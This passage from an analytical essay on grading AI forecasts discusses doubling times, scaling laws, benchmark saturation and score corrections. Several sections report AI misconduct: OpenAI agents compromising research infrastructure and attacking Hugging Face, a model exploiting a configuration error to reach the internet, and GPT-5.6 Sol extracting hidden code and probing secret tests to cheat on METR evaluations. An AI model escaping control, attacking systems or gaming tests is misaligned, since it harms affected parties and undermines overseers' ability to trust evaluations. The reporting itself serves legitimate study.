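If the milestone arrives during the second year instead, the result favours A by about 3.9 to 1, because A gave this a 13.4% chance and B gave it 3.5% (the ratio is 3.6 to 1 if the milestone arrives exactly at the two-year mark). The same observer would now put about 79% probability on A.

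| Year | If nothing has happened by the end of it | If the milestone arrives during it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 to 1 for B | 3.9 to 1 for A |
| 5 | 2.0 to 1 for B | 2.6 to 1 for A |
| 10 | 3.9 to 1 for B | 1.3 to 1 for A |
| 12 | 5.2 to 1 for B | About even |

Almost ten years must pass without the event to give B as much support as the event in year two would give A. This is fair, because B thought such an early event was very unlikely, but it means that evidence for slow progress accumulates gradually, whereas strong evidence for fast progress can arrive in a day. If both forecasters think an event is very unlikely, as with most catastrophes, a few years without it provide little evidence about which forecaster is right.

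The figures depend on how each forecaster spreads the probability across the years. If A had put nearly all of it on years three to five, two years without the event would be almost no evidence against A, but a fifth such year would count heavily against A.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if something else is true, such as "If no government restricts AI training, there is a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030." If a government does restrict training, the forecast is void, and the forecaster is neither right nor wrong.

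Some forecasts apply only if a condition holds throughout the wait, and a longer wait makes the condition more likely to fail. If there were a 20% chance each year of a serious slowdown, a condition of "no serious slowdown" would have a 51% chance of holding for three years but only an 11% chance of holding for ten. This adds another selection effect, because early milestones are more likely to arrive while the condition still holds.

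The AI Futures Project's dates have depended on a condition of this kind since August 2026, when its authors began to assume the fastest technically feasible progress. They admitted they hadn't been clear about this before. Their supplementary materials had implied that they allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none, so their older dates are also harder to grade.

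OpenAI had already begun to slow down. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a training method that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. But OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that research, smaller training runs and customer products continued, while its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on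 hold.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

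Voiding all the dates that depend on the AI Futures condition seems too harsh, even though the condition has failed on a strict reading. The two announced pauses total 25 days, and some work continued during them. Kokotajlo's simple calculation put the Automated Coder about 21 months away, so a 25-day delay would lengthen the wait by about 4%, whereas changing his doubling time from 5 months to 8 would add 13 months. Graders could move the deadline back by a month and still learn nearly as much from the result, although the true delay may differ from the number of days OpenAI announced.

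It is less clear whether these pauses broke the condition. A company that stops training because its models keep escaping may be choosing to go slower than it could, or it may have to solve a technical problem before it can continue. Halstead considers it plausible that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, will hold up the Automated Coder. If so, repairing the safeguards is part of developing the technology, and the condition still holds. The only example given of a slowdown is government intervention, so graders would have to decide how to treat a company's own pause.

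If a company kept a finished model from the public, that wouldn't by itself delay the arrival of an Automated Coder, which is defined by its usefulness inside the leading AI company. But outsiders couldn't test the model, and they may not learn that the milestone has arrived unless the company tells them.

Slowdowns also make forecasts of early arrival harder to refute than forecasts of late arrival. If an Automated Coder hasn't appeared by 2032, people who expected it in 2028 can blame the pauses. If it appears in 2028 despite several pauses, it would presumably have appeared by then without them, so people who expected it much later can't use the pauses to explain their error. More slowdowns may follow. OpenAI says it will slow or stop developing systems it can't adequately safeguard, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that laboratories and countries need tools to coordinate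 this kind of pacing.

Forecasters can keep their dates testable by also publishing an unconditional forecast. A forecaster might put the chance of avoiding a serious slowdown at 70%, and the chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 at 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Graders can score the 48% whatever governments and companies do, but they can't tell from a poor score whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the politics.

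## How scaling changes the expected wait

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 delayed the Automated Coder by about a month at most, whereas a slower doubling time could delay it by more than a year. The doubling time has this much influence because it multiplies the whole wait. After t months, a measure that doubles every T months stands at 2^(t/T) times its present value. Setting this equal to R, the target divided by the present value, gives the earlier trend formula in a shorter form:

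wait = T × log₂(R)

Suppose the best AI has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when an AI will reach 167 hours, which is a month of full-time work. The target is 10.4 times the present value, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times (log₂ 10.4). That takes about 24 months if each doubling takes seven months, 13.5 months if it takes four, and 10 months if it takes 89 days.

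Choosing a much longer target adds fairly little to the wait. A working year of 2,000 hours is 12 times as long as a working month, but reaching it takes only 3.6 more doublings, which adds about 14 months if each doubling takes four months.

### Choosing a doubling time

The seven-month figure comes from Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They gave AI models 170 tasks, most of which skilled people had also attempted while being timed, and calculated each model's 50% time horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release date gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

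In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, a set of new estimates based on a larger set of 228 tasks. Later estimates were near four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the same figure for METR's chart before its November update.

| Reading | Models included | Doubling time | Wait from 16 to 167 hours |
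|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Since 2019 | 207 days | 23 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |
| Later readings | Recent models | About 4 months | 13.5 months |

Two forecasters who agree on every measurement in METR's January data can still forecast dates a year apart if one fits the trend line from 2019 and the other from 2024. For a time horizon of one working year, their dates would be two years apart.

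It isn't obvious whether the longer or the shorter trend is right. The longer one draws on more models but includes a period of slower progress. The shorter one may reflect the current pace or a temporary burst. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025 and put little confidence in the trend for those years, although o3 was already well above the long-run line. Extending the longer trend gave a one-month horizon in mid-2029, while extending the shorter one gave a 50% chance of reaching that horizon by the end of 2027.

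*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, gives an example of a forecast window that was too long. When the researcher made a forecast for the end of 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by then. METR then estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, so one model had covered more than half of the doublings that the trend predicted for the whole year.

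Forecasters can also expect too short a wait if they assume that recent rapid growth will continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, because developers could increase their spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power and can no longer grow faster than the total.

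The choice of tasks affects the doubling time too. With METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and with the new ones it was 131, even though the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Costa compared seven models measured on both sets and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Kwa and colleagues also tried SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easiest problems, which would exaggerate the growth.

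Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also shows faster growth since April 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The AI Futures Project estimates that the index is currently growing by 15 points a year, which would mean one doubling every four months. This isn't fully independent confirmation of the four-month figure, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had measured.

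The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before:

| Each doubling takes | Wait from 16 to 167 hours | Wait from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 12 months | 21 months |
| The same time | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 15 months | 38 months |

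The assumption hardly matters over three or four doublings, but over seven it changes the answer by more than a year. If the first doubling took 4 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because the sum 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... converges to 40. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon.

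### When the starting level is wrong

If a forecaster overestimates today's level by a factor of k, the forecast date will be too early by T × log₂(k), where T is the doubling time. A tenfold error therefore shifts the date by 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, and by 13 months if it is four months.

Errors of this size are realistic. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few tasks remained that could show where its ability ended. At a four-month doubling time, the one-month mark was 1.3 doublings (about five months) away if the model's true horizon was 66 hours, and five doublings (20 months) away if it was 5 hours. Even a forecaster who knew the doubling time exactly would have had to give a range 15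 months wide.

METR's researchers are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon measured for any one model. If their tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon is too long by a similar factor, which raises the trend line without making it steeper. The length of a task also depends on who does it. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix software problems than the people who maintained the code. If horizons double every seven months, measuring the same AI against maintainers instead of contractors would delay the date it reaches a one-month horizon by 16 to 29 months.

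The required success rate matters in the same way. METR models the chance that an AI completes a task as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

The time horizon here is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and doubled at nearly the same rate. AI would therefore reach a given task length at 80% reliability about 14 to 18 months after reaching it at 50%.

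A new, higher measurement can also shorten the expected wait immediately. When LEAP asked its panel in April 2026 when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, the highest measured value was 1.5 hours. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at four hours on METR's chart. Eight hours is one doubling from there, so at a pace of one doubling every seven months, the wait drops from 17 months to seven.

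Naam mainly argues that forecasters are using the wrong level. In data from inside AI companies, AI completes real research tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates of these lengths based on the Capabilities Index are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. If these ratios stayed constant, real work would still reach the same milestones as the benchmarks, but a little over five doublings later, or about 20 months with task lengths doubling every four months.

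But Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would mean that the doubling time for real work is longer. The evidence for this depends on the success rate used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, using the middle length of each group, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend.

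The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which would mean a doubling time of more than a year and a half. This estimate is rough because it extends the curves to tasks far shorter than two hours. Still, it fits Naam's finding that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew slowly between June and October. AI at OpenAI seems to be getting better at difficult tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones. A forecast about work that people check could therefore come true well before one about unchecked work.

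### How long benchmarks last

Faster progress also shortens the useful life of a benchmark. If 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, METR's curve implies that an AI's score on tasks of a given length rises from 10% to 90% while its time horizon doubles 7.4 times. This would take more than four years at seven months per doubling, two and a half years at four months, and less than two years at 89 days. A benchmark with both short and long tasks would last longer.

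| Test | Launch | Early best result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first task set | March 2025 | 110 minutes (o3) | METR replaced it after 10 months |
| METR's second task set | January 2026 | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks the next month, and METR released an update with longer tasks in November |
| GDPx | November 2026 | 12% | Far from saturated at launch |

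When METR introduced its second set of tasks, it increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Longer tasks take longer to prepare and check, so test makers have to do more work each time task length doubles.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present GDPx as a test of the most valuable fields for AI. It covers subjects such as chip design, law and biology. If its scores followed METR's curve, the best score would rise from 12% to 80% in 5.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take about 23 months, until autumn 2028. The rise could be faster, because test makers often choose problems that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions published in 2025, excluded questions that the best models of the time could answer. A low first score on such a test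 partly reflects this selection, and a slightly better model may solve many of the problems.

A short benchmark life makes short-range forecasts easier to check, because a question about reaching 80% may resolve within a year or two, but it makes long-range forecasts harder to check. If a forecast for 2032 refers to a benchmark from 2026, the forecast will probably have been settled or the benchmark abandoned long before 2032.

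### Predictions made from smaller training runs

Some forecasts use the amount of computing power instead of the calendar. Developers call the relationship between computing power and a model's performance a scaling law. The most dependable ones predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, with a formula such as:

loss = a × C^(−b) + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, and c is the part of the loss that more computing power can't remove. Researchers train several small models, find the values of a, b and c that best fit their losses, and use those values to calculate the loss of a much larger model. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power removes 20% of the remaining removable loss. A model trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as a small model would have 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the small model's removable loss.

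The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using the run's partial results, and it proved accurate. Checking it only required reading off the final loss, so OpenAI could do that as soon as the run ended, without waiting for a product launch or arguing about criteria.

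But a prediction about loss does not directly show what a model will be able to do. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues first predicted models' general ability from their release dates or computing power, then used it to predict agents' benchmark scores. They forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. Anthropic had announced 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high. It took 11 months to check, rather than the length of a training run, but it concerned something closer to practical ability.

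### If computing power grows more slowly

Time horizons grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, but so did the computing power that developers used. If developers can't keep increasing it at the same rate, extending the trend will give dates that are too early. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the size of this error.

In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. When computing power grows more slowly, training runs therefore grow more slowly and, after a short delay, so does algorithmic progress. Since horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates in the past, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional:

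future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If computing power grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. The forecaster who expects an AI to go from 16 to 167 hours in 13.5 months would have to wait longer if the growth of computing power halved after six months. The horizon would have doubled 1.5 times by then, and the remaining 1.9 doublings would take eight months each instead of four, for a total wait of 21 months. For a target of 2,000 hours, the wait would rise from 28 months to 50. Distant milestones are delayed most because a larger share of their doublings happens after the slowdown.

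Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than under the simple trend. The researchers call the scenario mainly illustrative, and they started from the slower trend, in which horizons double every seven months. If horizons keep doubling every four months, AI would reach a one-month horizon before 2028, too early for the slowdown to delay it.

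A test of the model compared large and small versions of two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods were nearly the same within each family, so differences in computing power should explain most of the differences in time horizon. The relationship between the two was close to the expected straight line on a logarithmic scale, although it flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because the test covers only two families and they estimated most of the horizons indirectly from other benchmarks. Outsiders can't do much better, since only seven of the 62 AI systems in Costa's sample have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

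The model's most questionable assumption is that computing power limits research and labour does not. If so, AI systems doing research at AI companies can't speed up progress much, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run. METR investigated whether they do speed it up at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main result, which remained public, was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

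If time horizons sped up by the same factor of two, their doubling time would fall from four months to two, and the wait for them to grow from 16 to 167 hours would fall from 13.5 months to about seven. The wait would be about 10 months at the low end of the range, a factor of 1.3, and 4.5 months at the high end, a factor of 3.

The cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the acceleration will fade when spending growth does, as Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts. If AI research is the main cause, progress might stay fast even after growth in computing power slows. Since Anthropic hasn't published the evidence, outsiders may have to wait until spending growth slows to learn the cause.

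### When an ability costs too much

An AI may be able to do a task long before using it makes financial sense. This delays any milestone that requires AI to be cheaper than people, including the one in AI Impacts' survey. The delay is the number of times the price must halve, multiplied by the time each halving takes. If an AI's work initially costs eight times as much as a person's and the price halves every six months, the price must halve three times, so the milestone comes 18 months after the ability.

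The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the amounts people and AI agents have to spend to make the same improvement. Agents are often cheaper for small improvements and more expensive for large ones, and METR calls the budget at which the costs are equal the expenditure horizon. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two improved the speed by only about 1% and 1.5%.

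Researchers at AI companies are spending more on AI. OpenAI valued its median researcher's daily use of AI agents at $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% from September. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was at least $23,000. OpenAI doesn't pay these list prices for its own models, but it could have used the computing power to serve customers or run other experiments. If longer tasks keep requiring more computing power, some of the growth in time horizons reflects larger budgets, which can't grow this fast for long.

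The price of a given ability can fall quickly. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The most advanced work may therefore keep getting more expensive while last year's most advanced work becomes cheap. If a milestone depends on low costs, forecasters should project the price trend separately from the ability trend.

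### Why some expected dates move away

In August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was April 2027. By July 2026, it had moved 16 months later, to August 2028. Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder moved earlier, which is compatible with the change in the Metaculus forecast.

Part of the Metaculus change comes from the passage of time. If a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely every month, the median wait stays the same, so the median date moves one month later for every month without the event. Eleven months passed between the two Metaculus figures, and the median wait grew from 20 months to 25. Under this assumption, 11 of the 16 months of delay in the median date would have occurred without any pessimistic news.

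The expected date can also move later by more than the time that has passed. In the previous section, one forecaster gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 4 years and the other gave it 50% within 19. Someone who trusts them equally would expect the milestone in about 8 years. If two years pass without it, that person would trust the slower forecaster somewhat more and expect to wait another 9 years. The expected date has moved three years later after only two years, although nothing has gone wrong with the technology.

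Forecasters who rely on a measured trend can check it against new data before the predicted event happens. If the time horizon doubles on schedule, the median date stays the same and the wait shortens as time passes. If it doubles faster than expected, the date moves earlier. Kokotajlo can update on such measurements every few months, while someone forecasting a distant event with no intermediate measurements mostly learns that it hasn't happened yet.

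The two milestones also have different requirements. Metaculus's question asks for a single system that can pass a demanding conversation test, do well on a language-reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learn to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If a system had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the four conditions by some date, it would have only a 41% chance of meeting them all. Success on three can leave the expected date almost unchanged if the fourth looks difficult. AI companies have little reason to train one model for all four tests, and somebody has to run the tests before the question can resolve.

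An Automated Coder depends mostly on programming, where computers can often check the results. Developers can use these checks to train models, which is one reason coding has progressed so fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer tests, some of which require judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evidence like this can lead a forecaster to expect automated coding sooner and general AI later. But poor judgment could also delay an Automated Coder, because programmers at an AI company have to decide what to build as well as build it.

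Kokotajlo's date assumes the fastest technically feasible progress, while Metaculus forecasters have to allow for regulation, company pauses and other possible delays. If a serious slowdown becomes more likely, only the Metaculus date should move later. Kokotajlo's team adopted this assumption in the same update that shortened its forecasts, so some of the shortening may come from the assumption rather than from faster progress.

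## How a test result becomes an accepted outcome

Kokotajlo can adjust his dates every few months only because people keep testing new models and publishing the results. A score usually appears within weeks of a model's release. Finding out whether the score means what forecasters assumed can take much longer, and testers sometimes revise the score after the forecasts have been graded.

### From release to published score

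METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how the organisation evaluates a model. Staff first get access to the model and try it on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Then they run it six times on each task in the main set, for a total of roughly 1,000 runs. In theory this takes about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, programs and people look for runs in which the model cheated, and several reviewers decide how to score them. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

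METR can therefore publish on release day only if it had access beforehand. Comparing its log of additions with the developers' release dates shows how much the delay varies:

| Model | Released | Added to METR's chart | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
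| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. At that point Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no figure. METR doesn't have the staff to test every model, so it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable ones.

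A two-month delay can change the answer to a question with a year-end deadline, though it makes no difference to a forecast about 2035. Suppose one question asks for the longest time horizon METR has *published* by 31 December 2025, and another asks for the longest horizon of any model *released* by then. The first answer is the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, while the second is that of GPT-5.2, which was about six hours, judging by Lee's remark that Opus 4.6 doubled it. Nobody outside METR could have known the second answer until February.

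### When models outgrow the test

When METR added Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As with Opus 4.6, too few of the tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the task set, introduced in January, nearly saturated.

METR could say only that the Mythos horizon was at least 16 hours. That lower bound resolves a question about whether any model will reach 12 hours but not one about 24 hours, and it can't show whether a forecast of 18 hours or one of 60 was closer. Newsroom America dates METR's updated chart, with much longer tasks, to 20 November, 28 weeks after the notice. If horizons doubled every four months in the meantime, they roughly tripled while the best-known measure of them couldn't show the increase.

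Another model produced a stranger result in June. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

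| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The gap between 11.3 hours and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Neither figure is clearly right, because counting a run that used a shortcut as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task without the shortcut, and counting the run as a success overstates its ability if it couldn't. Discarding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit of that interval is more than five working years.

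METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust, so there is no single correct value against which to check a forecast of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. If a question asked whether METR would measure a horizon above 24 hours, an administrator could reasonably resolve it as No under METR's usual rule, or annul it because METR doesn't consider the measurement robust. Question writers could prevent this dispute by specifying in advance how to treat cheating, but few would have thought to do so before a model cheated this much.

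METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading systems, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems sensible for a safety assessment, but forecasters can't use the conclusion as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR assumed that it had.

OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. It adds that the arrangement wasn't formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. Some results that forecasters look for may be missing because a company objected.

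### Two scores on the same day

A score also depends on the harness, the software between the model and the test. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer. It scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task.

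A question asking whether any system would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 would have resolved Yes that day under one harness and stayed open under the other. OpenAI announced that Astra saturates the benchmark, while the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Both positions are defensible, because a customer may well use a model with its developer's own tools, while a forecaster who wants to know how fast models are improving needs the tools to stay the same. But plotting earlier models with the Standard harness and Astra with the other one would add a 37-point jump caused by the change of harness rather than by the model.

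The 2025 survey contains a less obvious case of the same problem, in its question on the FrontierMath benchmark. The organisers told participants that the best score was about 24%, a figure from OpenAI's own test of o3, but resolved the question with figures from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was only 18.7%. The median forecast was 40%, very close to the outcome of 40.7%. A forecaster who gave that median and accepted the 24% expected a gain of 16 points, while the gain on Epoch AI's figures was 22. The starting point was too high by about as much as the expected gain was too low, so the errors cancelled out.

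### Corrections after the answer

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following a small amount of data too closely. METR (2026) reported later that month that the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The 89-day doubling time METR published in January predates the fix.

A 20% cut is small next to the uncertainty in these measurements. It equals about a third of a doubling, so at four months per doubling it would move a trend forecast by five or six weeks. But it can change the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a model's horizon drops from 10 hours to 8, the answer to whether it passed nine hours changes from Yes to No.

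A further problem with the survey's OSWorld outcome, which rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after the first grading, is that OSWorld is continuously updated. A major revision in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and a tenth of the instructions have been rewritten since. Another tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. People who forecast in January 2025 were therefore predicting the score on a test that had largely been replaced by December. Resolution criteria can specify an old version of the tasks, but those that use live data would still run on the current web.

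FrontierMath needed more extensive repairs. In June 2026, more than five months after the survey's deadline, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The new version of the hardest tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has 43 problems, down from 50. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the 40.7% was probably too low. Finding out by how much would require running the old models on the new version.

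The correction to SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems, might change what people should learn from a forecast. The survey's median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, so forecasters seemed to have expected too high a score. Epoch AI found this puzzling. It doubted that flawed problems had held scores down, because other analyses suggested that only 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed.

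Eight weeks after the deadline, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass those tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, which is below the median forecast.

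The real limit is less clear. Epoch AI had seen 87% of the problems solved by at least one model, so models must have passed some of the faulty tests. One explanation, suggested by OpenAI's audit, is that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Either way, the forecasters' seven-point error is weak evidence about whether they overestimated AI, and it may have more to do with the benchmark.

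These corrections don't change who won if the criteria refer to the test as it stood. But anyone using the result to decide whose next forecast to trust should use the corrected figures.

### What a forecaster can take from the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones in 2026 but audited the evidence instead, because he found it couldn't support those forecasts. His record runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed (their developers don't release the model itself) and 35 open-weight (anyone can download them).

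Only seven systems in the sample have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Among the closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. If a new closed model outperforms a compute-based forecast, outsiders can't tell whether its developer used more computing power than expected or used it more efficiently, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts for the next model.

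Costa also counted the sources of the 71 quantitative results in his record. METR's current set of horizons supplied 52 of them, or 73.2%. He measures diversity by squaring each source's share of the results, adding the squares to get 0.542, and dividing 1 by that sum, which gives 1.85. The record includes 16 sources but is only about as diverse as if two had contributed equally. If METR has misjudged how long its tasks take people, all 52 results are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them doesn't remove the error. Likewise, when two forecasters reach the same date from METR's data, the second forecast adds little confirmation.

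METR's change of task sets also affects how forecasts are graded. At Costa's rate of 1.206 new doublings for each old one, tenfold growth on the old scale becomes about sixteenfold growth on the new one. A forecaster who predicted tenfold growth in 2025 could therefore appear too cautious in 2026 without having been wrong about AI. Costa's rate fits METR's own figures fairly well, since dividing the old tasks' 165-day doubling time by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days from the new tasks.

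This conversion rate is based on only seven models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390. Tenfold growth on the old scale could therefore correspond to between 10.5-fold and 25-fold growth on the new one. Costa estimates that METR would need to measure about 31 models on both scales to reliably detect a 10% difference. Anyone who wants to settle an older question with METR's November tasks will need another conversion, and retesting dozens of old models is expensive.

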